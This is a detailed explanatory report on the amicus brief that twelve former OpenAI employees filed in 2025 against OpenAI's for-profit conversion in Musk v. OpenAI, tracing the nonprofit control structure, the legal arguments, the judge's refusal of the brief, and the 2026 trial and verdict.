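# The April 2025 amicus brief by twelve former OpenAI employees against the for-profit conversion

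## Who filed the brief, and in what case

On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, asked a federal judge in California to let them file a brief, as non-parties, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk had helped found OpenAI as a charity in 2015, then left and later started a competing company. He accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the purpose for which he had donated money. The former employees backed him on one point, that the charity controlling OpenAI's business could not give up that control without violating its mission. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, represented them. The judge refused the brief within weeks. This report relies on press accounts for the brief's contents.

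### The nonprofit and its business

OpenAI began as a non-profit research company with no investors or products. OpenAI (2015) announced that it would develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Musk were co-chairs, and they and other donors committed $1 billion, but OpenAI received much less. OpenAI (2024) later counted $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, along with computing credits from cloud companies.

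The mission came to centre on artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and makes it OpenAI's mission to ensure that such systems benefit all of humanity. OpenAI can pursue this by building AGI itself, but the Charter also counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps someone else achieve that outcome.

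By then the founders had fallen out. In the countersuit it filed two days before the former employees' request, OpenAI (2025) said Musk quit because Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever refused his demands to control the enterprise or merge it into his car company, Tesla. He left the board in February 2018. OpenAI also wrote that Musk had pledged the $1 billion and never came close to paying it, although the 2015 announcement had credited that sum to the whole group of donors.

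Advanced AI needed more computing power than donations could buy, so in March 2019 the nonprofit set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any return above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

Besides the financial cap, the structure included terms governing control, and these were the ones the former employees would later defend. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it at any one time, and only members without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the subsidiary's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all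 of their stake as a result. This warning appeared in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork.

Under this arrangement OpenAI raised a little over $100 million and then $1 billion from Microsoft, released its first product in 2020 and launched ChatGPT in 2022. In December 2024 it proposed replacing the arrangement by turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The PBC's stated benefit would be OpenAI's mission, and it would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff to pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

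OpenAI gave two main reasons for the conversion. Investors at the scale it now needed wanted ordinary shares and a less unusual structure, and the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the work. It also said the nonprofit's shares would make it one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. According to *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure*, a Reuters report in The Star, OpenAI had to complete the change by the end of 2025 to secure a $40 billion funding round.

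The plan would have left the nonprofit in existence, and probably very rich, but without its power over the business. Critics thought the loss of power mattered more than the gain in wealth, partly because of who can go to court. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, argued that these officials could enforce the nonprofit directors' duty to put the charitable purpose first. It added that in a PBC, only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they have every reason to favour profit.

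### Musk's lawsuit

Musk first sued in a California state court early in 2024 but dropped the case. He sued again in federal court on 5 August 2024, nearly five months before OpenAI published its plan. In his *Complaint* (2024), Musk accused Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into co-founding a sham charity by promising that it would put safety first and make its technology open. He alleged that they then moved the charity's technology and staff into a web of for-profit affiliates in partnership with Microsoft. The fifteen counts included fraud, breach of contract, false advertising and racketeering.

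Musk sought damages, tripled under the racketeering statute, and a trust over any gains the defendants had derived from his contributions, which Fortune (2024) put at $44.6 million over five years. He also asked the court to order the defendants to keep their alleged promises to him and to declare OpenAI's exclusive licence to Microsoft void. If the court would not void the licence, he wanted it to rule that GPT-4 and its successors already amounted to AGI. The licence did not cover AGI, so that ruling would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best models.

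An amended complaint in November 2024 expanded the case to 26 claims, according to Claims Journal's *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (2024). Musk's AI company, xAI, and Shivon Zilis, a former member of OpenAI's board, joined as plaintiffs, and Microsoft became a defendant. Some of the new claims concerned competition, such as the allegation that OpenAI had made investors promise not to fund its rivals. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2024), Musk and Zilis also added a claim that mattered more for the former employees, breach of charitable trust. It alleged that OpenAI had accepted gifts for a stated charitable purpose and was now using them for a different one. OpenAI had already called the federal suit part of a campaign to harass it for Musk's competitive advantage.

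Musk also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the restructuring until a trial could settle whether it was lawful. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025. The parties had no written contract or gift agreement, only emails, which she found "highly suggestive" but insufficient. *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that at a hearing the month before, she had remarked on the size of the sum to hand over "on a handshake". She wrote that the threshold question of whether a charitable trust was ever created "remains a toss-up", as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Musk and a group of investors had recently offered $97.4 billion for control of the nonprofit's assets, and the judge thought the bid undermined his claim that the conversion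 would do him irreparable harm.

The defeat was much narrower than the headlines suggested. A plaintiff who wants an injunction before trial has to show that he is likely to win. A toss-up is not enough, though he may still win at trial. The judge took the underlying issue seriously enough to offer an early trial on it, citing the public interest and the "potential for harm if a conversion contrary to law occurred". Otherwise, according to Courthouse News' *No injunction for Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), the full case would probably not have been ready until 2027 or 2028. On 4 April she set the trial for 16 March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Musk-Altman Fight Over OpenAI Overhaul Set for March Trial*, 2025), and she put the antitrust claims on hold.

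When the former employees filed their brief, the judge still had to rule on the defendants' motions to dismiss before that trial. A motion to dismiss asks a judge to end a claim because it would fail in law even if every fact alleged were true. MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025) describes the brief as a filing against dismissal.

### The request to be heard

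An amicus brief, from the Latin for "friend of the court", is a submission from someone who is not a party to a case, offered to help the court decide it. Those who file one seek nothing for themselves and have no right to be heard, and in this court they need the judge's permission, called leave, to file. The advocacy group Encode had already sought leave in the same case. Its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) asked to support the part of Musk's injunction request that concerned the restructuring. Encode submitted its proposed brief with the motion so that the judge could read it.

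If Gonzalez Rogers had granted the former employees leave to file, their brief would have become part of the court record and she could have considered its arguments in her next rulings, as Goldman (2025) explains in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. Permission to file would not have made them parties or given them a say in how Musk ran his case.

Goldman names all twelve: Todor Markov, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Steven Adler, Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Gretchen Krueger, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. According to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform*, between them they worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024, so at least one joined before the capped-profit subsidiary existed.

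Most of the signatories had held titles in policy or in research on AI safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Bloomberg's description of the group as "data scientists and technicians" omits this. According to Reuters, the signatories said they had held technical and leadership roles. Kokotajlo had been a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. In a letter supporting a California AI safety bill, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) gave their former positions as member of technical staff and member of policy staff. Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, was by April 2025 a researcher at Anthropic, a direct competitor. Goldman gives no other signatory's new employer. OpenAI said that "some" of the group worked at Anthropic but did not name them.

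Lessig had been connected with former OpenAI staff for about a year. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage the company. Altman said he had not known about this and was embarrassed by it. Kokotajlo later recalled on a podcast, quoted by Gazetteer SF, that Lessig offered his services for free after the Vox story and that he accepted. Lessig also opposed the restructuring outside this case, signing the Not for Private Gain letter less than two weeks after filing the request.

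A second well-known lawyer, Eugene Volokh, may have been involved. A commenter on the online forum post *11 former OpenAI employees filed an amicus brief* (the press counted twelve) had read the court docket and reported that Volokh had entered an appearance for the group. Volokh is an expert on the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the commenter wondered whether his involvement was linked to the non-disparagement agreements. He may instead have joined because Lessig teaches in Massachusetts, and a lawyer from outside California ordinarily needs a local colleague to appear in this court. The comment is weak evidence that Volokh was involved, and even weaker evidence of his reasons.

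### What the signatories stood to gain or lose

In the brief, as quoted by NBC San Diego, the signatories claimed a "significant interest" in the case because it concerned a mission and a structure that they "helped shape during their employment". This is a non-financial interest in seeing old commitments kept.

OpenAI hinted that the brief's signatories had another motive. Its statement to the press said that it was only adopting "the same structure as other AI labs like Anthropic", where some of the former employees now worked, and xAI. The remark was also aimed at Musk, who owns xAI. The comparison has limits, because neither company was a charity giving up control of its business. But it was fair to raise the former employees' interests, since someone employed by Anthropic might gain if a court made it harder for OpenAI to raise money.

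Markov, at least, was acting against a large financial interest of his own. His three-page declaration, the most personal part of the filing, attacked Altman's honesty. On the day of the filing, he told Goldman that he stood "to lose a lot of money" if Musk won, because much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity. The 2019 structure capped what employees and investors could earn, while the December 2024 plan promised ordinary shares. A court order blocking the plan could also have endangered the funding that supported OpenAI's $300 billion valuation.

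Markov's OpenAI equity makes it hard to explain his part in the filing as a favour to his new employer, because the outcome he argued for threatened his own savings. His stake does not show that he was right about OpenAI. He was also speaking only for himself, and how much OpenAI equity the other eleven held is not on record.

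## Why the former employees said the nonprofit must keep control

The former employees mainly argued that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it agreed to give up control. They reasoned that OpenAI owed its duty to humanity and that the nonprofit's control held the business to that duty. Without that control, they said, nobody could rely on one of OpenAI's main safety promises. They added that OpenAI had used the structure to recruit them, so dropping it would also betray people who had joined or donated because of it.

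The brief backed Musk on this point, but Markov wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk", in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. Five of the twelve joined Lessig in signing the Not for Private Gain letter, which cites the brief and explains the legal reasoning at more length than any press account of the brief does.

### Control and the mission

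OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in someone else's interests. Humanity cannot vote or hire a lawyer, so someone has to act for it. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board did so, and the attorneys general could sue the directors if they failed. According to The Decoder, the signatories said the December 2024 plan would "remove central control mechanisms".

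OpenAI's leaders had once held much the same view. In 2019 a user of the online forum Hacker News asked Brockman why OpenAI had not become a PBC. According to the Not for Private Gain letter, he replied that it needed custom rules, including a fiduciary duty to the Charter and "Full control to OpenAI Nonprofit". His reply is good evidence for the signatories because he was explaining why OpenAI had not chosen the form it proposed five years later.

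But a duty to humanity does not by itself require a particular corporate structure. In the same Charter, OpenAI said it expected to need "substantial resources" and had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI turned out. If investors would not fund a company under nonprofit control, the nonprofit might end up controlling a laboratory too far behind to have that influence. Giving up control could then serve the mission better. So the signatories also needed to show that keeping control did more for the mission than whatever OpenAI could get in exchange for it.

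The letter's signers argued that no price would be enough for the nonprofit's control. They imagined a nonprofit devoted to the safe development of nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. The analogy is a strong objection to OpenAI's planned programme for the nonprofit, since grants for health care, education and science would do little to make AGI safe. It is a weaker response to OpenAI's argument about capital, which was that the project itself would fall behind without the change.

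### The promise to help a rival

The signatories' most specific example was the Charter clause usually called "merge-and-assist", although it does not mention a merger. In the Charter, OpenAI said it worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

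Suppose a careful rival has a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, and OpenAI is a year behind. OpenAI could try to catch up by shortening its safety tests, or it could stop competing and lend the rival its researchers and computers.

A nonprofit board has good reason to stop competing. It owes investors no duty to maximise their returns, and every investor has signed an agreement accepting that the Charter comes first. Under the Charter, the mission succeeds if OpenAI's help lets someone else build AGI that benefits everyone, so the board would be doing its job by stopping, even though stopping would be very expensive.

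A board that answers to shareholders would have different incentives in the same situation. Much of the company's value depends on the hope that it will build AGI itself, so helping the rival could wipe out most of what the shareholders own. PBC directors may weigh the public benefit against that loss, and could lawfully decide to help. But the shareholders could vote them out, and only shareholders could sue over how the directors weighed the two. The signatories wrote that such shareholders would have an incentive to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety". They also warned, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025), that powerful AI could end up "concentrated among its shareholders".

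The signatories concluded that OpenAI could "no longer credibly commit" to the clause. Credibility matters well before anyone is close to AGI, because rivals will prepare for a race if they expect one but have less reason to rush if they expect OpenAI to stand down.

OpenAI had made a similar argument itself. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which it published in February 2023, listed the clause and the profit cap as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. But OpenAI did not mention the Charter when it announced the December 2024 plan.

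However, the clause was weaker than this makes it sound. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious, and it could always find that none was. The wording also fits a race with one clear leader, because helping one of three equally advanced companies would not end it. Nonprofit control made it possible for OpenAI to keep the promise, but an outsider would have struggled to prove that OpenAI had broken it.

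Later events suggest that control could not guarantee the promise's survival either. By April 2026, OpenAI had restructured on terms that, it said, left the nonprofit in control. That month, Altman (2026) published a new statement of OpenAI's guiding principles, *Our principles*. He wrote that OpenAI expected to collaborate at times with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. As Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, he no longer mentioned stepping aside for anyone. Altman did not say whether the Charter still applied.

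### What OpenAI told its staff

The former employees were best placed to describe what OpenAI had told the people it hired. They said executives had regularly assured staff that nonprofit control was "critical" to the mission. According to Firstpost, they described a late 2020 all-hands meeting where Altman called the nonprofit's governance and oversight "critical" to putting safety and broad social benefit ahead of short-term profit. Some people reportedly turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI's work ethical.

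Altman gave a fuller public account in May 2023, in his *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*. He said OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures that it remains focused on this long-term mission" and listed its safeguards. The nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit subsidiary. Each director had to act for the mission, and the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". Binding commitments capped profits, most directors were independent, and the nonprofit would govern any AGI. Nineteen months later, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the for-profit. The letter's signers asked what had changed in the meantime and complained that OpenAI had not explained it.

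The testimony is stronger evidence than the account of the meeting, because it is on the public record and Altman chose the words himself. The account came from people who already opposed the restructuring, more than four years after the event, and nobody had yet cross-examined them, though one of them, Rosemary Campbell, later testified at the trial. But at least one prominent person outside the group remembered joining on similar terms. Jan Leike, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said of the restructuring, "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI".

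OpenAI could still answer that describing a structure is different from promising to keep it. Altman told the Senate in 2023 how OpenAI worked at the time, and a company can later change its structure. The 2019 announcement was more of a commitment, because OpenAI said it was bound to its mission "legally and personally" however the world evolved. But that commitment was to the mission, and the dispute was over whether it included the structure.

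The signatories based their charge of betrayal on this history. Removing the nonprofit's control would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders", Lessig wrote, according to NBC San Diego. This is persuasive as a moral claim for anyone who gave up another job because of the structure, but it is harder to sustain as a legal claim, because being misled does not in itself give an employee the right to stop a charity from selling its assets. Donors have a stronger legal position, but they still need to show what purpose they gave for.

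### Whether the Charter binds OpenAI

The Charter is probably not enforceable on its own. OpenAI introduced it as the principles it uses "to execute on" its mission, so it is a statement of policy. The nonprofit's governing document is its articles of incorporation, which state that its purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity and rule out "the private gain of any person".

The Not for Private Gain letter therefore based its legal case on the articles. It cited *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision, which held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. An action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to the purpose exceeds the charity's powers, even if the directors get a good price. The letter also cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case in which the state's attorney general sued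 to stop the Hershey charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in the chocolate company. The court doubted that even a premium for control could make up for the loss. That ruling does not bind courts in Delaware or California, but it shows that judges can treat control as worth more than its sale price.

In this legal argument, the Charter serves as evidence of what the articles mean. Delaware courts consider such evidence only if the articles are ambiguous, while California courts are somewhat more willing to consider it. The agreements that investors and employees signed also gave the Charter some contractual force. But they seem designed mainly to stop investors from complaining when OpenAI put the Charter ahead of returns, and it is much less clear that they let employees force OpenAI to do so.

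A commenter on the forum post *AISN #51* thought the Charter was among the worst documents for OpenAI in the case, and that former staff describing it as binding hurt OpenAI further. The commenter also saw a problem with timing, because Musk had to show what he relied on when he donated, and OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, two months after he left the board. Some of his donations may have come later, but the Charter can't explain the earlier ones. The signatories' evidence was more useful for showing how people at OpenAI understood the mission than for proving what Musk had been promised.

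### Markov's charge against Altman

In his declaration, Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" and wrote that he had "directly lied" to staff about his part in making people who left sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements. Markov inferred from this that Altman was probably lying about other important matters, including his commitment to the Charter. According to Goldman, Markov called the Charter "a smoke screen" that attracted idealistic people "while providing no real check on OpenAI's growth".

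Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces Vox's description of the agreements as so strict that even admitting one existed would break it. It also includes Altman's May 2024 response, in which he said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity (shares an employee had already earned). He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

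Within days, Vox published leaked documents that made this hard to accept. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that holds OpenAI's employee equity. Business Insider reported that several passages gave OpenAI sweeping power over that equity. Other senior executives had signed papers with similar provisions, and some departing employees had only a week to sign or risk losing their shares, according to Gizmodo.

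The signature proves that Altman approved documents containing the power to take equity back. Executives sign many documents, so it does not prove that he had read those passages, or that he knew staff were using the power to keep people silent. Markov's claim that Altman "directly lied" therefore goes further than the documents do, although missing a provision this important, in the company that held his employees' savings, would still reflect poorly on a chief executive. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman when Goldman reported them.

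Whatever Altman knew, the charge bears on the argument about control. If the nonprofit lost its power over the business, the public would have to rely much more on management's word that the mission still came first, and Markov was giving a reason not to trust that word. But his declaration also fits poorly with the rest of the brief. If the Charter had provided "no real check", the public might not lose much by losing the structure that was supposed to enforce it.

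### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI told the press that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere and our mission will remain the same", and that its for-profit arm was adopting a structure its rivals already used.

The assurance that the nonprofit would not disappear was true, but it did not address the signatories' complaint that the nonprofit would lose control. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, who had led AI policy at OpenAI, had already warned that a rich nonprofit alongside the public benefit corporation could make matters worse by giving the corporation more leeway to become a "normal company".

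The assurance about the mission is partly right, because the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity has stayed since the Charter. But Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the versions in OpenAI's successive filings and found that for 2024 OpenAI had deleted almost everything else, including any mention of safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, also noted the loss of the word "safely". The shorter statement gives people less text to cite when they try to hold OpenAI to its mission, though it does not make the company's work less safe.

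The comparison with rivals was also out of date. xAI had given up its PBC status in May 2024, almost a year before OpenAI cited it, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. OpenAI may well not have known, since Fortune (2025) still described xAI as a PBC in May 2025. Still, xAI's change shows how easily a company can drop PBC status when no charity controls it.

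OpenAI's serious argument was about money. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. By December 2024, it was pointing to the hundreds of billions that major companies were putting into AI. In its April 2025 countersuit, it added that every significant competitor could offer ordinary equity to investors and staff. Investors in its latest funding rounds had insisted on the right to withhold money, or to get it back with interest, if OpenAI did not simplify its capital structure. This put real pressure on OpenAI, because $40 billion depended on the change.

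But these complaints were mostly about the profit caps. OpenAI could replace capped profit interests with ordinary shares without taking control away from the nonprofit, since a company can issue ordinary shares while a charity keeps the power to appoint its board. The Not for Private Gain letter made this point, and said OpenAI had never explained why simplifying its finances required the nonprofit to give up control. OpenAI's only stated reason touching on control was that the board could not "directly consider" investors' interests. The letter's signers answered that the board could already consider those interests whenever doing so served the mission, and was barred only from putting them above the mission.

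OpenAI undercut its own case in May 2025, when it said that the nonprofit's board would keep control of the planned PBC after all. Fortune reported that Altman conceded it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company", which is a much weaker claim than that the nonprofit had to give up control. A year later he testified at the trial that a for-profit structure had been the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The twelve former employees could have accepted that, because OpenAI had had a for-profit business since 2019 and they were defending the nonprofit's control over it.

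### What nonprofit control had achieved

The hardest evidence for the signatories to explain was Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. The nonprofit's board dismissed him on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It had the legal power to do this without any investor's consent. Within three days Microsoft had offered Altman a job, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the board resigned. The upheaval also threatened a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, which gave many employees a financial reason to want him back. Altman returned on 22 November, and only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat.

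The episode shows that the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little control if the staff will follow him out and a partner is ready to hire them. It does not show how the directors would have handled a direct conflict between profit and safety, because their stated complaint was about candour. The same thing could happen with the merge-and-assist clause. If the nonprofit's board ordered OpenAI to help a rival, employees' shares would lose most of their value, and many employees could leave for a company that was still competing. The board would then have formally kept its promise, but OpenAI would have few researchers left to help the rival.

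The Not for Private Gain letter anticipated the objection that the structure had failed. It listed OpenAI's lapses, including rushed safety tests and a broken promise to give 20 per cent of the company's computing power to a safety team. It argued that a commitment the company keeps breaking needs to be enforced, and that removing it would leave nothing to enforce. This is a reasonable answer as far as the attorneys general are concerned, because their power does not depend on the staff's loyalty. Although they could not make researchers stay at OpenAI, they could go to court to stop the nonprofit from giving up control.

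## Why the court refused the brief, and how the lawsuit ended

On 1 May 2025, less than three weeks after the former employees asked to file the brief, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) denied them leave in a footnote to *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*. Her one-sentence explanation was that the proposed brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to resolve. She did not comment on whether the assertions were true, or on whether the nonprofit could lawfully give up control.

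In the same footnote she denied OpenAI's request to take account of documents from Musk's abandoned state lawsuit, which she did not find helpful either. She also cancelled a hearing planned for 28 May because she could decide the motions on the papers. She was setting aside whatever she did not need, so her refusal of the brief is little evidence of her opinion of the former employees.

### Why the facts could not help

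The judge was ruling on motions to dismiss, so she was deciding only whether Musk and his co-plaintiffs "had plausibly alleged something legally actionable", as Eugene Volokh wrote the same day on his legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). Volokh disclosed that he had been local counsel on the former employees' brief, which suggests that Lessig simply needed a lawyer based in California.

The brief described a late 2020 meeting where Altman reportedly called the nonprofit's governance "critical". This account could not help the judge, because she was testing Musk's complaint itself. If the complaint already alleged that OpenAI had promised to remain a nonprofit, she had to assume that was true, and a witness who could confirm it added nothing. If the complaint did not mention the meeting, she could not use the meeting to make up for what the complaint lacked. OpenAI had also had no chance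 to question the people making the claim, since each side can examine the other's witnesses and documents only later in a case.

An outsider can still help a judge at this stage by explaining the law. The Not for Private Gain letter cites Delaware and Pennsylvania cases on charities selling control, and such a brief might have done the same. But even that might have been redundant by April 2025, because Gonzalez Rogers had already refused in March to dismiss the claim closest to the former employees' argument, breach of charitable trust.

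The history in the brief also had little bearing on the claims the judge did have to rule on, most of which depended on what OpenAI's founders had told Musk. She dismissed his false advertising claim partly because, on his own account, he agreed to fund OpenAI in June 2015, six months before the public announcement he complained about. He had also helped write the announcement. What Altman told his staff five years later had even less to do with Musk's decision to donate.

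### Why Encode may have fared better

The court apparently accepted a brief from Encode, the advocacy group that had asked in December 2024 for permission to file one. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post by a pseudonymous blogger who had gone through the court documents, reports that the judge accepted briefs from both Encode and the attorney general of Delaware.

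Encode had argued much the same thing as the former employees. It quoted the merge-and-assist clause and asked how a company that had to seek returns for investors could legally stop competing with a rival. It called control over AGI a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price. It also quoted an October 2022 message in which Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". Encode said the nonprofit's board could not do that after the restructuring.

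Gonzalez Rogers did not compare the two briefs, so the existing explanations are commentators' interpretations of her decisions. Like the former employees, Encode did not have the consent of all the parties, though some commentators wondered whether it did. Encode told the court that Musk's side consented but that OpenAI, Microsoft and two individual defendants did not, and Law360 lists a filing by Microsoft opposing Encode.

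Another plausible reading is that Encode offered a view on policy, while the former employees offered testimony. Encode had no inside knowledge and worked from OpenAI's public statements, Delaware's corporate statutes and opinion polls. The former employees recounted meetings and assurances, which a court would normally want to hear from a witness under oath. But Encode's brief also made factual claims, such as a survey finding that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. If this reading is right, the judge objected to contested, first-hand facts rather than to facts in general.

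The most convincing explanation is that the briefs addressed different motions. Encode supported Musk's request for an injunction, and its whole brief was about the public interest. A judge deciding such a request looks at evidence and must consider the public interest, along with the plaintiff's chance of winning, the risk of irreparable harm and the balance of hardship between the parties. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Gonzalez Rogers even considered newspaper articles, though she gave them little weight because they were hearsay. The public interest is not part of the test for a motion to dismiss, however. This explanation fits her statement that the former employees' brief did not help with the issues "needed to resolve the instant motions".

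The judge had admitted several such briefs in a 2020 case, which Encode's motion cited. So she might well have accepted the former employees' brief if they had filed it four months earlier, alongside Encode's. It would probably not have changed the result, because the former employees had joined OpenAI in 2018 or later and could tell her little about whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust.

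### The claims that survived

The judge allowed most of the lawsuit's core claims to proceed towards trial. MLex's *OpenAI, Altman win narrowing, but not full dismissal, of US claims* (2025) counts seven claims that went forward, some of them against fewer defendants than Musk had named.

| Claim | Remaining defendants | What Musk alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of implied contract | OpenAI, Altman | Their conduct created a binding agreement, which they broke |
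| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman, Microsoft | They unfairly kept benefits gained at his expense |
| Interference with contract | Microsoft | It induced OpenAI to break the agreement |
| Constructive fraud | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | They abused a relationship of trust, and he lost by relying on them |
| Fraud | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | They promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and did not mean it |
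| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | They used charitable gifts for another purpose |
| Aiding and abetting breach of fiduciary duty | Microsoft | It knew of the trust and helped them violate it |

The judge dismissed Musk's claim for breach of an express contract because emails exchanged over several years did not form one. She also dismissed the racketeering claims but allowed him to rewrite them.

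OpenAI had argued that Musk brought the fraud claim too late, because the law allowed three years and Altman had told him about the first for-profit entity by email in 2019. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the email did not concern the nonprofit itself, which was the subject of the alleged promises, and that she could not settle the question on the record she had. The timing of Musk's suit decided the case a year later.

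### A signatory on the witness stand

In January 2026 the judge rejected a last attempt by OpenAI and Microsoft to avoid a trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). The trial opened in Oakland in late April. On 7 May Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had signed the brief as Rosemary Campbell. Unlike the amicus brief, her testimony counted as evidence. It is unclear whether any of the other eleven testified or gave a deposition.

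Campbell said OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity had attracted her to the company, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. By 2024 she was on its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and worried particularly that a few companies would control most of the capability. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a TechCrunch report, quotes her testimony that people at OpenAI commonly talked about AGI and safety when she joined, but "over time it became more like a product-focused organization". After Altman's return in November 2023, she was concerned that the new directors had less safety experience than those they replaced.

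At the end of 2024 OpenAI told Campbell that it was dissolving her team. It also closed its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control. OpenAI let the staff look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She told the jury that OpenAI would find it hard to fulfil its mission if nobody did that work.

OpenAI's lawyers asked her whether she understood that developing AI took enormous computing power, such as Microsoft supplied. According to The Mendocino Voice, she agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". TechCrunch reported a larger concession, that significant funding was likely necessary. Her distinction fits the Charter's provision for helping someone else succeed, but not its requirement that OpenAI stay at the cutting edge, which is expensive.

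Campbell's testimony carries more weight than the brief's account of the same years because she gave it in court, where OpenAI could challenge it. It is good evidence that OpenAI's priorities had changed, but it gives less support to the argument about nonprofit control. OpenAI closed both safety teams while the nonprofit still had full legal power over the business, which suggests that nonprofit control had not prevented the change.

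The same day, the jury watched a recorded deposition that dealt more directly with control. Natasha McCauley, who sat on the nonprofit's board from 2018 until she resigned after Altman's reinstatement, said she had believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". But the structure worked only if management kept the board informed, and the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Although McCauley did not sign the brief, her account supports Markov's complaint about Altman's honesty and shows why his honesty mattered to the board's control.

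### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their decision covered three of the seven surviving claims: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach.

The statute of limitations gave Musk three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. He filed his federal suit on 5 August 2024, so the trust claim was late if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrong before 5 August 2021. For unjust enrichment, the cut-off was 5 August 2022. Musk said he discovered that Altman and Brockman had broken their promise only in 2022, when he concluded that OpenAI was operating as a for-profit business worth $20 billion. OpenAI offered evidence that he had known by 2021.

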